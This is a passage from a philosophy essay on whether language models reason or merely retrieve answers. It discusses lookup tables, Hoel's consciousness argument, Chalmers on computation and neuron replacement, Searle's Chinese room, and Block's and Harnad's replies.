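Some critics nevertheless describe language models as if they were tables. In Yetman's statement of this hypothesis, training encodes pairs of inputs and outputs in the parameters, and the model responds by retrieving outputs, with an element of chance. One of Yetman's examples is Emily Bender and colleagues' description of language models as "haphazardly stitching together" sequences from their training text. Yetman notes that this could just mean that models combine words according to statistics. On that reading, the description covers the models' task but not how they perform it. It would need a stronger reading to imply that models look up their answers.

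If the stronger claim were right, a model would fail on inputs unlike its training examples, as a multiplication table fails on numbers outside its range. Yetman argues that two experiments contradict this. In the first, Li and colleagues trained a small network on millions of games of Othello, written as lists of moves with no rules and no picture of the board. Up to 99.99 percent of the moves it produced were legal. The researchers then retrained it on games that left out a quarter of the game tree, the branching set of ways a game can go, and 99.98 percent of its moves in ordinary games were legal. A network that only looked up stored games could not have done this. It probably didn't rely on crude shortcuts either, because a legal move in Othello has to trap a line of the opponent's discs, though many narrow rules together might achieve the same score.

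Patel and Pavlick gave a language model a prompt with sixty examples that paired color names with numerical codes for amounts of red, green and blue, all from a limited part of the spectrum. They then asked it to name colors from another part. The correct name was among the model's three most probable answers 34 percent of the time, compared with 13 percent when they scrambled the pairings at random. When they instead rotated the whole color space, so that every pairing was new but the relations between colors stayed the same, the figure was 36 percent. The model was still wrong about most colors, although the marking was strict enough to reject "wine" for "dark red". But stored pairs of codes and names would have been little help after the rotation, so the model must have made some use of the relations.

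Even if models retrieve answers approximately, Yetman says, they still use internal representations, because a program has to represent features of the input in order to compare them. Yetman's example is a translation program that stores "kitten" with the French *chaton* and indexes it by pairs of letters: ki, it, tt, te, en. Given "kitty", which it does not store, the program finds three of these pairs in the word and returns *chaton*. The same point applies to the writer Ted Chiang's comparison of a language model to a blurry JPEG of the web, because compression may be how representations form.

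This is a good defense of representations, but it doesn't show that the program understands anything it translates. "Kitchen" also shares three letter pairs with "kitten", so the program would translate it as *chaton* too unless it had stored a better match. A system can handle inputs it hasn't stored and still be doing something much closer to retrieval than to reasoning.

Yetman accepts that models sometimes look answers up, and that their behavior alone cannot show how they reached a particular answer. Similarly, a driver who finds a school from an unfamiliar starting point may have used a map, tried every road or kept turning right. The evidence against the table hypothesis is strongest where researchers can also intervene on a model's internal states.

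### Hoel's argument from substitutes

Even if a model is not a table, it might matter that a table could in principle give all the same outputs. Hoel (2025), in *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, bases an argument on this possibility, though its conclusion is about consciousness rather than reasoning.

Hoel starts from the requirement that a scientific theory of consciousness be testable. Researchers test such a theory by comparing its predictions, which are based on how a system works, with what they infer from the system's reports and behavior. Hoel then considers replacing the system with one that works differently but has the same outputs, which leaves the researchers' inferences unchanged. If the theory's predictions change, they no longer match the inferences, and Hoel counts the theory as falsified. If the predictions depend only on outputs, they can never conflict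 with the inferences, and Hoel calls the theory trivial.

A theory could base a prediction that a table is conscious only on the table's inputs and outputs, so only a trivial theory could make that prediction. Hoel then connects the table to a language model through a network with a single, perhaps enormously wide, layer between input and output. This network can approximate the language model as closely as one likes, and a table can reproduce the network's outputs. If a theory implies that the language model is conscious, but its predictions differ across the three systems, the substitution falsifies it, and if it predicts that all three are conscious, it is trivial. Assuming that some informative theory of consciousness is true, Hoel concludes that language models are not conscious.

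An earlier critic of substitution arguments objected that a functionalist theory's predictions should change together with the inferences. Hoel replies that such a theory is trivial because it depends only on outputs.

Hoel thinks humans escape the argument because they learn continually, and no static system can replace a learner. A system is static if earlier inputs cannot change its response to a later, identical input. But Block's tree machine is not static by this definition. In the toy version, the aunt answers the question about relativity differently the second time, because the first question moved the machine to a new place in the tree. Hoel must either accept that a table can learn by keeping its place or give a stricter definition.

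The argument is weaker still when extended to reasoning. It assumes that the only evidence for consciousness in such systems is their outputs, but there is other evidence about whether a system is calculating. For example, changing the adding machine's counter changes its answer predictably, and the table has no counter to change. The theory that only the adding machine adds therefore makes a testable prediction, and a table with the same outputs does not refute it.

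Hoel also says that the only important difference between the single-layer network and the table is compression, which is a poor basis for a theory of consciousness. Compression matters more for intelligence, as Dowe and Hájek's proposal suggests, because a system that cannot store all its replies has to produce some of them in another way. But compression alone is not enough for intelligence, since a program that answered "yes" to every prompt would cover all 10^5000 of them with almost no storage.

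## Replacing a brain neuron by neuron

Copying a reasoner's organization might be enough to make a system a reasoner, even though producing the same outputs may not be. Chalmers defends a view of this kind. He argues that a computation specifies a pattern of causal organization and that having a mind depends on such a pattern. If both claims are true, a silicon copy of a brain that kept the pattern would have a mind too. Because of cases like Block's table, he does not base his view on the Turing test.

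### What it takes to implement a computation

A program written on paper does nothing, so Chalmers first has to explain when a physical system implements a computation. The simplest case is a finite-state automaton. It has a finite number of internal states, each just a label, and a rule for what happens at every combination of state and input. For example, a turnstile has the states "locked" and "unlocked". A coin unlocks it, and a push then lets someone through and locks it again.

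Each rule has the form (S, I) → (S′, O), where S is the present state, I the input, S′ the next state and O the output. A physical system implements the automaton if one can label its physical states so that every rule holds. For each rule, being in a state labeled S and receiving I must reliably cause the system to enter a state labeled S′ and produce O. Many physical states can share a label, so a turnstile with a scratch still implements the same automaton.

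The state of a combinatorial-state automaton is a vector, a list with one value for each part of the system. The rules specify how each part's next value depends on the parts' current values and the input. To implement the automaton, a physical system must have a separate part for each value, and Chalmers requires these parts to occupy different regions. He uses this kind of automaton to describe causal organization formally, since it specifies the parts, their possible states and how they affect one another.

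A very small adder shows what the vector contributes. It takes two numbers from 0 to 3, each written as two binary digits, and gives their sum as three digits. One version consists of logic gates and works in two steps, like a child adding in columns. It first adds the right-hand digits and stores two results: the right-hand digit of the sum, and a carry that is 1 only if both digits were 1. Then it adds the left-hand digits and the carry. Between the steps, its state is the vector

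[left digit of first number, left digit of second number, carry, right digit of sum]

For 2 + 1, or 10 + 01 in binary, the vector is [1, 0, 0, 1]. The second step adds 1, 0 and the carry of 0 to get 01, then puts the stored 1 at the end to get 011, which is 3.

The other version contains a list of sixteen lines, one for each pair of numbers. Its first step selects the line for 2 + 1, and its second prints the 011 stored there. The two adders give the same answers for all sixteen sums.

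The gate adder and the table can even count as the same finite-state automaton. The gate adder reaches only twelve vectors, because a carry of 1 never occurs with a right-hand digit of 1. Suppose we replace each vector with a single label, and give every line of the table the label the gate adder would have for that sum. The lines for 2 + 1 and 3 + 0 will share a label. All the automaton's rules then also hold for the table.

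The two adders are different combinatorial-state automata. The gate adder has a separate part for the carry, so we can intervene on it. If we force the carry to 1 during 2 + 1, the vector becomes [1, 0, 1, 1] and the answer is 5. The same intervention adds 2 to each of the twelve sums that normally have no carry from the right-hand column. In the table, "the carry is 1" could only mean that the selected line is 1 + 1, 1 + 3, 3 + 1 or 3 + 3. No part of the table holds the carry, so we can't change it without changing the digits.

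### Putnam's rock

Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary physical system implements every finite-state automaton. Shagrir points out in *Computation Implementation Cognition* that a rock and a human being would then have the same functional organization. If the right organization were enough for a mind, the rock would have a mind too.

In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, Chalmers (1996) reconstructs the argument using a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 and an automaton that alternates between two states, A and B. Radiation and other outside influences ensure that the rock is never in exactly the same total state twice. We can therefore label all its states in the first, third, fifth and seventh minutes A, and the rest B. The rock then goes through the sequence ABABABA, as the automaton requires. With different labels, it would go through the states of any other automaton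 that takes no input.

Chalmers replies that an automaton's rules have to hold counterfactually. A state labeled A must reliably lead to a state labeled B, but if the sun had come out at 12:03, the rock might have entered a state with no label. The rules must also hold for states that never came up, so if a rule takes C to D, the rock must be built so that it would go to D if it were in C. Putnam's labels match only a trace, the sequence of states in a single run. Similarly, a written record of the gate adder's vectors during 2 + 1 would match that run, but changing the carry in the record would not produce a 5.

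Bishop (2002) argues in *Counterfactuals cannot count* that every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run over a limited time, which is a weaker claim than Putnam's. Chalmers can accept this, because he denies that a trace is enough for experience or reasoning. His denial is harder to defend for experience. The philosopher Tim Maudlin has asked how blocking a connection that is carrying no signal could change what somebody is now experiencing. But the idea of reasoning already includes counterfactuals, because when we say that a child worked out 2 + 1 and did not just recite the answer, we are partly saying what the child would have done with 2 + 2.

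Chalmers then finds a way around his own reply. Suppose the rock contains a clock, which goes through a fixed sequence of states whatever happens around it, and a dial, which stays wherever someone sets it. With the dial at 1, we label the successive clock states with the automaton's run from its first state. With the dial at 2, we label them with the run from a state that has not yet come up, and so on until we have used all the automaton's states. All the transitions are now reliable, so the rock implements any automaton without input we choose. Chalmers concludes that such automata are unsuited to describing a mind, because each can only follow fixed sequences. A videotape of a person's life also goes through the right sequence, but it could not have responded if something different had happened.

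Automata with inputs are harder to implement, and Putnam made a more limited claim about them. He said that any system with the right dependence of outputs on inputs implements every automaton with that dependence. If so, having the same functional organization would amount to having the same behavior. Chalmers illustrates the problem with two automata that print 0 whatever number they receive. The first does nothing else, while the second does a long calculation to find out whether the number is prime and then prints 0 in either case. It would be absurd if every machine that implemented the first also implemented the second.

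Yet a simple machine can do so if it keeps a record of its inputs. We label each possible record with the state that the prime tester would have reached after those inputs, and the transitions are then correct even for inputs that never arrive. (Chalmers adds a dial to cover states that an automaton cannot reach from its starting point. But turning the dial would not change the machine's outputs to suit those states, so the general result is safe only for states the automaton can reach.)

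Block's conversation machine keeps this kind of record, because its position in the tree shows everything the judge has typed so far. It may therefore implement every finite-state automaton that would hold the same conversations, including one that gives each total state of the aunt's mind a single label. Chalmers finds this troubling. Single labels also allowed McDermott's table to match a program state for state.

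The trick does not carry over easily to a combinatorial-state automaton, because every part must respond correctly to every combination of values in the others. An automaton with 1,000 parts and ten possible values for each has 10^1000 states, and the rules cover all of them. Chalmers admits that a false implementation is still logically possible if each part stores a complete record of all the parts at every step. With three parts, the records triple in length at each step, so after 100 steps they are about 5 × 10^47 times as long. A false copy of a brain, which has far more than three parts, would outgrow the universe in a fraction of a second of the brain's life. Chalmers thinks a better definition should exclude such systems anyway, perhaps by requiring a uniform mechanism behind each rule, but he leaves the details open.

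In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) restate his idea in terms of interventions. Suppose we intervene on a system, let it run and translate the result into the terms of a computation. On their account, the system implements the computation if we would always get the same result by making the corresponding change in the computation and running it.

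Two circuits each receive two pairs of binary digits and report whether the pairs are alike, meaning that the digits match in both pairs or in neither. The first circuit checks each pair and compares the results. The second also checks the first pair, but it ignores the result and computes its answer directly from all four digits. Overwriting the result of the check on the first pair with its opposite reverses the first circuit's answer but doesn't change the second's. Even so, the second circuit implements the first under a sufficiently ingenious translation. In this translation, whether the second pair matches is worked out from the other values, and overwriting the check in the first circuit corresponds to partly rewiring the second.

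Geiger and colleagues say that whether a system implements a computation depends on which translations we allow. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that, under reasonable assumptions, any neural network can be mapped to any algorithm if the translation is unrestricted. So interventions alone do not remove Putnam's problem. Chalmers's rule that each part must have its own region is the right kind of restriction, but probably too strict. Chalmers himself notes that a computer with virtual memory moves a value from place to place. Trained neural networks also usually spread information over many overlapping units.

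Users impose a more practical restriction. Egan (2012), in *Metaphysics and Computational Cognitive Science*, points out that nobody could make money selling a rock as a calculator. Even if some pattern of quantum states in the rock mirrored addition, people could not tell those states apart, so they could not use the rock to add. She adds that cognitive scientists seldom describe minds as combinatorial-state automata. They say, for example, that a desert ant finds its nest by computing its displacement from the nest, and only sometimes go on to propose an algorithm. Without an algorithm, the explanation names only the function that the ant computes, and two systems that compute the same function may be only weakly equivalent.

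### Properties that depend only on organization

Chalmers calls a property an organizational invariant if it survives every change that preserves a system's causal organization. Such changes include moving the system, stretching it, replacing a small part with another that does the same local job, and replacing a mechanical link with an electrical one. Most properties don't survive all of these. An airplane on the ground can have the same causal organization as one in the air, but it isn't flying. If we gradually replaced the parts of a digestive system with pieces of metal that interacted in the same pattern, it would eventually stop breaking down food. Being a hurricane isn't an invariant either, because a hurricane needs wind. Adding by carrying is an invariant, because the gate adder would still carry if it were made of clerks passing slips of paper.

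A stomach implements some computation, as every physical system does. A computer could implement the same computation without digesting anything, so the computation isn't what makes it a stomach. Chalmers claims that minds are different, and that any system that implements certain computations has a mind because it implements them.

His argument for this has two parts, one for each kind of mental property he distinguishes. Psychological properties, such as belief, learning and perception, concern what a mind does, while phenomenal properties concern what it is like to have an experience.

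For psychological properties, he relies on the philosophers David Armstrong and David Lewis, who define mental states by their causal roles. On this view, the belief that it is raining is roughly the state that seeing rain tends to cause and that tends to make a person who wants to stay dry take an umbrella. A copy with the same causal organization has a state with the same causes and effects, so it also has the belief.

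Inference fits this pattern well. Suppose a woman believes that the shop closes at six and that it is now seven. These beliefs lead her to conclude that the shop is closed, and if she had believed it was five, she would have concluded something else. In a copy of her brain's organization, the corresponding states would produce one another in the same way, and altering the belief about the time would have the same effects. If reasoning consists in this kind of dependence among states, a claim about reasoning requires only the first half of the argument.

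The first half is short because it rests mostly on the definition. Someone who denies that causal role is all there is to belief can reject it without further argument. In particular, anyone who thinks that reasoning requires experience will need the second half as well. Harnad (2012), in *The causal topography of cognition*, ties cognition to feeling and holds that a computation can simulate the causal structure of cognition but not implement it. In a note added in 2011, Chalmers says that computation cannot wholly explain states that represent something, because they also depend on experience and the environment. The two halves are therefore harder to separate for understanding a sentence than for adding numbers.

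### The surgery and the switch

The second half of the argument concerns experience, and *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers, 1995) gives it in full. "Qualia" are the felt qualities of experience, such as the way red looks. Chalmers supposes, in order to refute it, that a silicon copy of his brain would have no experience. Surgeons could turn the brain into the copy by replacing one neuron at a time with a chip. Each chip would receive the electrical and chemical signals that the neuron used to receive, compute the neuron's response and pass it on. Once the surgeons had replaced two neighboring neurons, they could connect the two chips directly. At the end, chips would have replaced every neuron, and the patient would have behaved normally throughout.

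If the final patient has no experience, it must have disappeared either suddenly or gradually. If it disappeared suddenly, replacing a single neuron made the difference between a rich visual field and nothing. Chalmers thinks this would require a kind of jump that no known fundamental law contains. If it faded gradually, some patient in the middle, whom Chalmers calls Joe, has only a faint remnant. Joe watches a basketball game and exclaims about the bright red and yellow uniforms, but he experiences only a tepid pink and a murky brown. He is rational and attentive, yet he is wrong about almost everything he experiences. People who are blind and deny it can be just as mistaken, but their ability to form beliefs is impaired, while Joe's works as well as anyone's. Chalmers concludes that experience most probably doesn't fade.

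This leaves open whether the copy might see blue where the original sees red. To exclude that, Chalmers divides the replacement into ten stages. If the copy does see blue, two neighboring stages must differ noticeably, because red and blue are too different for ten unnoticeable steps to lead from one to the other. Yet at most a tenth of the brain changes between those two stages. The surgeons build that tenth in silicon, install it beside the neurons as a backup, and fit a switch that puts either circuit in control. When the patient looks at an apple and someone flips the switch, his experience should change from red to blue. But his causal organization is what it would have been without the flip, so he isn't disposed to say that anything strange has happened, and he forms no new judgment. Someone could flip the switch back and forth, and his experience would alternate between red and blue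 without his noticing, even while he paid full attention. Chalmers finds this extremely implausible and infers that the experience never changes.

Both arguments are about what is plausible, and Chalmers says they are not proofs. They also have small gaps. If the copy runs much faster than the brain, no switch can connect the two. A very slight change of shade might go unnoticed. If the switch controlled half the brain, one might say that flipping it created a new person, who would have no reason to notice a change.

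John Searle describes the same surgery differently. In a passage from *The Rediscovery of the Mind* that Chalmers quotes, the patient's experience shrinks while his behavior stays the same. The doctors hold up a red object and ask what he sees. He wants to cry out that he is going blind, but he hears his own voice, outside his control, say that he sees a red object. On this account, the patient knows that his experience is shrinking, but his knowledge has no effect on what he says.

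Chalmers replies that the system has no room for these new thoughts. The remaining neurons are in the same states they would have been in without the surgery, and those states supported ordinary thoughts about the object. Searle presumably doesn't mean that the chips are having the horrified thoughts. So nothing in the way the patient's brain works would correspond to his amazement. Searle also suggests that the surgery might leave the patient paralyzed, but then the chips would not have preserved the brain's organization, and the case would be irrelevant.

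This reply is strong against anyone who thinks that beliefs must make some difference to how a system works. Searle could still insist that chips and neurons support different thoughts even when they work the same way, but he would then need to explain why the material matters. His story is weaker against the claim about reasoning than against the claim about experience, because something in the patient's head still recognizes the object as red, understands the doctors' question and answers accurately. The story shows a loss of reasoning only if reasoning has to belong to the conscious patient who is listening to his own voice.

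### How far the argument reaches

The invariance argument covers systems that have the same fine-grained causal organization and are in corresponding states, so it doesn't cover a sleeping twin of someone awake. It also doesn't guarantee properties that depend partly on the environment. If someone knows that the shop is closed and we move her to a town where it is open, she may keep the belief, but she no longer has the knowledge. Chalmers's copy has whatever the brain contributes to such states.

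The argument also leaves open which materials could have the organization that consciousness requires. Mogensen explains in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the laws of nature might allow only neurons and similar cells to have it. The principle would still be true, but there would be no silicon copies for it to apply to. The same would follow if neurons did something that no chip could compute, though Chalmers sees little evidence of that. Chalmers also limits the claim about experience to what is possible under the actual laws of nature, so an unconscious copy that is merely conceivable doesn't refute it.

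Two systems can share an organization in Chalmers's sense and still differ physically in ways that matter to a psychologist. Miłkowski (2011), in *Beyond Formal Structure*, imagines a machine made of steel and rubber that reads "T" or "F" on a paper tape and prints the opposite. If its worn reading head tears the tape, no symbol appears, and nobody could have predicted this from the machine's description as a combinatorial-state automaton. The description also leaves out real time. Psychologists depend on response times and breakdowns, so this is a good objection to using such automata as complete theories in cognitive science. It doesn't refute the invariance argument, which allows copies to wear out differently, but it means a copy could have the same thoughts as the original and still fail some of the tests psychologists use to find out how a person thinks.

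Chalmers's argument gives a sufficient condition for having a mind, so it doesn't settle whether a system with a different organization has one. Block's Martians might think, but the argument gives no reason to believe they do. The same is true of any machine not built by copying a brain's organization, including a language model.

The argument also doesn't cover Block's table, because the table keeps the aunt's replies but none of the interacting parts that produced them in her. Chalmers's wording does not always make this clear. He says the organization must be fine enough to determine how the system is disposed to behave. But an automaton with a single label for each total state of the brain would also determine that, and Block's table might implement such an automaton. His wording therefore has to be read together with his requirement that the state have separate parts, as it would if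 the brain were described neuron by neuron.

One might still try to extend the argument to the lookup table by continuing the surgery. A chip could use a small lookup table to find its neuron's response without changing the organization at the level of neurons. The surgeons could then replace two neighboring chips with one table that gave the pair's responses, then do the same for a thousand chips, and so on until one table replaced the whole brain. The patient would say the same things at every stage, so his mind may seem no more able to fade during this series than during the original one.

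But Chalmers's argument also depended on Joe's judgments, which stayed the same because every part of his brain, or its replacement, went on interacting with the others as before. When the surgeons merge parts into tables, they remove some of those interactions and may also remove the states that made up the patient's judgments. His thinking and experience could then disappear together, leaving no conscious, rational person to be mistaken about his experience. We could not tell from the patient's reports when this happened, because the tables would produce the same reports. We would have to know which level of organization his thinking depends on, and Chalmers says only that in the brain it is probably the level of neurons or something coarser.

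## The Chinese room and other simulators that copy the inner workings

Even if we knew which level of organization thinking depends on, a machine that copied a brain at that level might not think. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argues that a machine could reproduce every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain and still understand no Chinese. He is arguing against "strong AI", the claim that a computer with the right program literally understands things and that its program explains how people understand them. He does not object to "weak AI", which treats computers as tools for studying the mind.

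### The room

Searle's example of strong AI is a program by Roger Schank and his colleagues at Yale that answered questions about stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, it arrives burned to a crisp, and he storms out without paying. The story doesn't say whether he ate the hamburger, but people can work out that he didn't, and Schank's program could draw the same sort of conclusion from stored information about restaurants. Searle's argument is therefore about simple inference as well as language.

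Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines being locked in a room with three batches of Chinese writing and some rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. The people outside call the first batch a script, the second a story and the third questions, and they call the symbols he returns answers. They also give him stories and questions in English. Eventually his answers in both languages are as good as a native speaker's, but he understands only the English ones. With the Chinese, he does everything a computer following the same rules would do, so he concludes that the computer wouldn't understand Chinese either.

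From outside, the room looks like Block's conversation table, but Searle's objection is different. He argues that a man could follow the rules without understanding Chinese, no matter how sophisticated the rules are. They could even be the program that a Chinese speaker's mind runs, if it runs one. Searle says his point is not that two machines can give the same outputs while working on different principles. In Scientific American (1990), he extended the argument from Chinese to thinking in general.

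Many people reply that the man is only part of a system that includes the rules and the paper, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answers by having the man memorize the rules and do all the work in his head. The system is then part of him, and Searle says that since he doesn't understand Chinese, no part of him can. This doesn't follow in general, because a part can have a property that the whole lacks, as when a tall man has short fingers. Hayes, Harnad and colleagues (1992) debate this step in *Virtual Symposium on Virtual Mind*. The computer scientist Donald Perlis objects that strong AI predicts a second, higher-level mind of which the man is unaware, and that Searle simply asserts there isn't one. The psychologist Stevan Harnad answers that the argument rests on plausibility and was never meant as a proof. Unlike any computer, the man can tell us honestly that he is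 only shuffling symbols. That is good evidence about him, but he would say the same thing if there were a second mind, so we can't use his report to settle whether there is one.

### The water pipes

Some of Searle's critics proposed a program that would simulate the synapse firings in a Chinese speaker's brain while she understands a story and answers questions about it. They argued that if the machine running it didn't understand the story, neither did the speaker. Searle thinks the proposal fails, and he also finds it odd coming from supporters of strong AI, which was supposed to explain the mind without anyone having to study the brain.

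Searle imagines a man who operates an elaborate set of water pipes, in which each connection corresponds to a synapse. When Chinese symbols come in, the man looks up in an English rulebook which valves to open and close. After he has made all the right "firings", the Chinese answer comes out at the other end. Searle says that neither the man nor the pipes understand Chinese. In reply to anyone who thinks that the two together might, he points out that the man could carry out all the firings in his imagination, without the pipes.

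Searle objects that the machine "is simulating the wrong things about the brain". It copies the formal structure of the neuron firings but not the brain's power to produce understanding. He compares understanding to photosynthesis and lactation, which depend on particular chemistry, but he allows that Martians might have minds with brains made of something other than neurons. He argues that anything that thinks must have causal powers equal to the brain's, and that no program can guarantee those powers, because the same program could run on water pipes or on pebbles and a roll of toilet paper.

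Searle and Chalmers both say that what matters about a brain is causal, but Searle means its power to produce understanding, while Chalmers means the pattern in which its parts affect one another. Searle's description of the pipes doesn't settle whether they have that pattern. Suppose the man works out every valve setting from the incoming symbols alone and then turns the valves in order. If someone forced a valve open, he would carry on as before, so the valves would only display the brain's firings, like a written record. Now suppose he checks the valves' current positions before each turn. Forcing one open would then affect the others, as an extra firing in the brain would affect other neurons. Only this second version copies the organization, and Searle means his verdict to cover it too.

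His case for that verdict is mostly that pipes seem the wrong kind of thing to understand a story. But up close, a brain can seem like the wrong kind of thing too. In a footnote to *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block reports a warning by the philosopher William Lycan. If you shrank to the size of a molecule and stood inside someone's sensory cortex, you would see molecules bouncing about, and it might seem absurd that they had anything to do with experience. Our sense of absurdity is therefore a poor guide, though this doesn't show that the pipes understand.

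### Block's three simulators

Block gives his warning while discussing his own examples. He is looking for unintelligent devices that, unlike his conversation table, don't need exponentially more resources as a conversation gets longer. A simulator may be able to keep solving the same equations for as long as the judge keeps talking.

The first device starts from the positions, velocities and charges of all the particles in your body. It computes how the light from the screen will affect those particles, and so what your fingers will type. (Block assumes Newtonian physics for simplicity.) The second does the same with a theory of the nervous system and the present states of your neurons. The third uses a theory of psychology and the states of your psychological mechanisms. Each could control a robot that behaved as you would. Block nevertheless calls all three "arguably" unintelligent. He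 says that when you would be doing philosophy, the first device is only computing particle trajectories to mimic you doing it.

Block sketches part of an argument for the third device. Someone asks who your favorite philosopher is, and you think for a moment and say "Heraclitus". The robot converts the question into a description of its sound, uses its description of your mind to deduce what noise you would make, and makes that noise. Block then replaces the robot's computer with a tiny person who speaks only Chinese and has a manual in Chinese about your psychology. This person can deduce that you would say "Heraclitus" without understanding the question or the answer. The robot manipulates descriptions of your thinking, and Block sees no reason to suppose that doing so is itself thinking.

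The example is very close to Searle's, as Block acknowledges in footnote 22, but Block draws a narrower conclusion. He believes some systems in which people move the symbols are intelligent. He says we are justified in calling this robot unintelligent because the causal relations among its states "do not mirror the causal relations among our mental states". So he objects to how the robot is organized, whereas Searle would object to the robot however well it was organized.

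Whether the organization is missing depends on how the device makes its deductions. Suppose someone has a written description of the adding machine and wants to predict what it will print for 47 × 36. She could go through all 36 rounds on paper, updating the counter and the running total each time. Or she could notice that the machine adds 47 once per round, and do one long multiplication. Both methods use the description, but only the first has a counter. If we change that counter from 18 to 20 halfway through, she will get 1,786, as the machine would if we made the same change to its counter.

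Similarly, a simulator might store a number for each of your neurons and update it from the numbers for the neurons connected to it. This device would have your brain's organization at the level of neurons, so Block's footnote would give no reason to call it unintelligent. The particle simulator might have that organization too, but it would be harder to find because a neuron gains and loses particles, so the set of numbers corresponding to it would change. The psychological simulator is easier to fault because it could skip steps, and even if it didn't, it would copy you only at the level its theory describes. So a simulator doesn't fail just because it works from a description.

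In the footnote, Block sides with organization, with some reservations. His condition can't be a general requirement for intelligence, because his Martians think although their psychology doesn't mirror ours. It makes better sense as a condition on devices whose only claim to think is that they copy somebody who does. He also doesn't accept that organization is enough for a whole mind. He begins the paper by offering support to people who doubt this, and in the footnote he also describes a robot that one small person operates by attending to one column after another of a posted table. The person's attention plays exactly the causal role that each of the robot's states is supposed to play, yet Block uses the case to question whether the robot has any experience.

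### Simulated fires and furnaces

Searle says that a computer simulation of a fire won't burn down the neighborhood, and a simulated rainstorm won't drench anyone. He sees no more reason to expect simulated understanding to understand. Other versions of the comparison use a hurricane, and Harnad (1990), in *Lost in the Hermeneutic Hall of Mirrors*, uses airplanes and furnaces. People can interpret a computer's symbols, step by step, as the states of a furnace, so the two can be formally equivalent, but the computer isn't a furnace because it doesn't heat anything.

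Chalmers agrees that a simulated hurricane is not a hurricane, but says that the comparison misses the point. A simulation with the right organization reproduces a system's organizational invariants, the properties that depend only on its organization, and merely simulates its other properties, such as heat. If thinking is an invariant, a computer with a thinker's organization will think. The simulated furnace therefore can't show that simulated thinking isn't thinking unless we already know that thinking, like heating, is not an invariant.

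Unlike simulated heating, some simulated activities clearly produce real results. If a laptop simulates the adding machine, the 1,692 it produces is a real answer. Searle would reply that the original machine doesn't understand its answer either. A computer can print "4" after "2 plus 2 equals", he says, but it doesn't know that "4" means 4, and only its users treat the symbols as numbers. Harnad says much the same about the abacus. So the question for reasoning is whether a system must understand what its symbols mean to reason with them, and examples about fires and furnaces don't help answer it.

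Chalmers also accuses Searle of confusing a program with the machine that runs it. A program is only a set of symbols, but in a running computer, circuits and voltages cause changes in one another much as neurons do. Searle partly anticipates this objection when he says that formal properties have no causal powers of their own except the power to produce the next stage of the formalism when a machine is running. Chalmers could accept this and reply that his argument needs only that one power.

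### From a brain to a single demon

Chalmers answers the Chinese room with a longer version of the neuron-replacement argument. We replace each neuron with a small demon instead of a chip, and the demon responds to its neighbors' signals as the neuron did. Then we let one demon do the work of two neighboring demons, and we continue until only one demon is left. A symbol on a slip of paper now records the state of each original neuron. The demon reads the slips, follows the rules and writes down each neuron's next state. He could also memorize the slips and do everything in his head, like the man in Searle's room.

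This differs from the surgery in which one lookup table after another replaces the brain's parts, because the demon keeps a separate slip for each neuron. If somebody changes one slip from "firing" to "silent", the demon will write something different on the slips that depend on it. The argument therefore depends on the slips, not on the number of demons.

Chalmers sees no stage at which the system's experience could plausibly change or vanish, so he concludes that the final system has the same mind as the brain. The demon doesn't share that mind, because he only makes sure that the slips affect one another in the right way. Chalmers says we should no more expect him to have the system's experiences than those of an ant that crawls inside his skull. Likewise, the system in the Chinese room can understand Chinese even if the man who operates it doesn't.

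Demons are useful here because they can be as fast as the argument requires. A human brain has about 86 billion neurons, so a person who updated one slip a second would need some 2,700 years to go through them all once. That person would be too slow to exchange signals with living neurons, and the intermediate stages would fail. The argument also depends on treating a link that runs through the demon's eyes and hand as equivalent to a direct link between two neurons. The two are equivalent if we describe the system slip by slip, but on a finer description the brain has billions of parts acting at once, while the paper system has one demon and a great many slips that do nothing by themselves.

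### Harnad's rejoinder

In his commentary on Chalmers, Harnad argues that a running simulation has causal structure, but the wrong one. In a computer model of the solar system, nothing orbits and nothing exerts the planets' gravity. The hardware follows its own equations, and it "mirrors" the planets only in that we can interpret its symbols as standing for them. Similarly, an artificial heart pumps blood, but even an exact computer model of a heart does not. Harnad thinks the same is true of thinking, and that people would see this if thinking were visible to anyone besides the thinker.

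Harnad also thinks that Chalmers's switch between neurons and silicon proves nothing. Suppose feeling depends, like heat, on some physical process that the silicon lacks. Switching to silicon would then turn feeling off, but the system would go on saying "I am feeling", now falsely, because Chalmers has stipulated that its behavior stays the same. Harnad leaves open whether such an unfeeling double could exist. He argues only that Chalmers can't rule it out with a premise that prevents anyone from detecting it. He suggests that feeling may require some physical property that a computation doesn't determine, though he doesn't claim that only neurons can feel.

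Chalmers (2012), in *The Varieties of Computation*, replies that Harnad includes the nature of the parts in causal structure, while Chalmers means only the pattern of interaction among them. A running program physically has that pattern, however anyone interprets it. He also says his argument about the switch concerns what the subject would notice, not what observers could detect. Harnad discusses a switch between a conscious being and an unconscious one, but Chalmers thinks the patient who alternates between experiencing red and blue without noticing is a harder case for Harnad.

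Harnad leaves that case unanswered. But the subject's failure to report or act on any change follows from Chalmers's stipulation, so it can't count as a discovery about experience. Chalmers has to assume that a rational, attentive person couldn't be so wrong about his own experience while his brain was working normally, and Harnad has to assume that such a person could. Harnad must also assume that there is no reasoning without feeling, since he counts nothing as cognition unless it is felt. Someone who thinks unfelt reasoning is still reasoning can ignore much of this dispute.

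Such a person would still have to deal with Harnad's other requirement, that a system's symbols mean something to it only if it can pick out and handle the things they refer to, as a robot with real senses and limbs might. Searle rejects this remedy. He imagines himself inside the robot, receiving symbols that, unknown to him, come from its camera, and says he still wouldn't understand anything. They agree that the simulated furnace gives off no heat and that a program isn't enough for a mind, but they disagree about what would have to be added.

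### Two complaints about simulation

Someone who says a machine "only simulates" reasoning may mean that it lacks a reasoner's organization, as Block says of his robot. Or they may mean that it has that organization but that this is not enough, as Searle says of the pipes.

Critics can make either complaint about the Chinese room. The computer scientist Patrick Hayes, a participant in the 1992 symposium, defends strong AI by denying that the man in the room runs the program. In a computer, a rule that enters the processor causes the next change, whereas the man reads the rule and decides to obey it, and he could decide not to. For Hayes, the man is like a programmer tracing a program with pencil and paper, so it doesn't matter whether he understands Chinese. But this seems too strict. Computers also stop when the power fails, and as long as the man follows the rules, each step depends on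 the last in the way the program requires.

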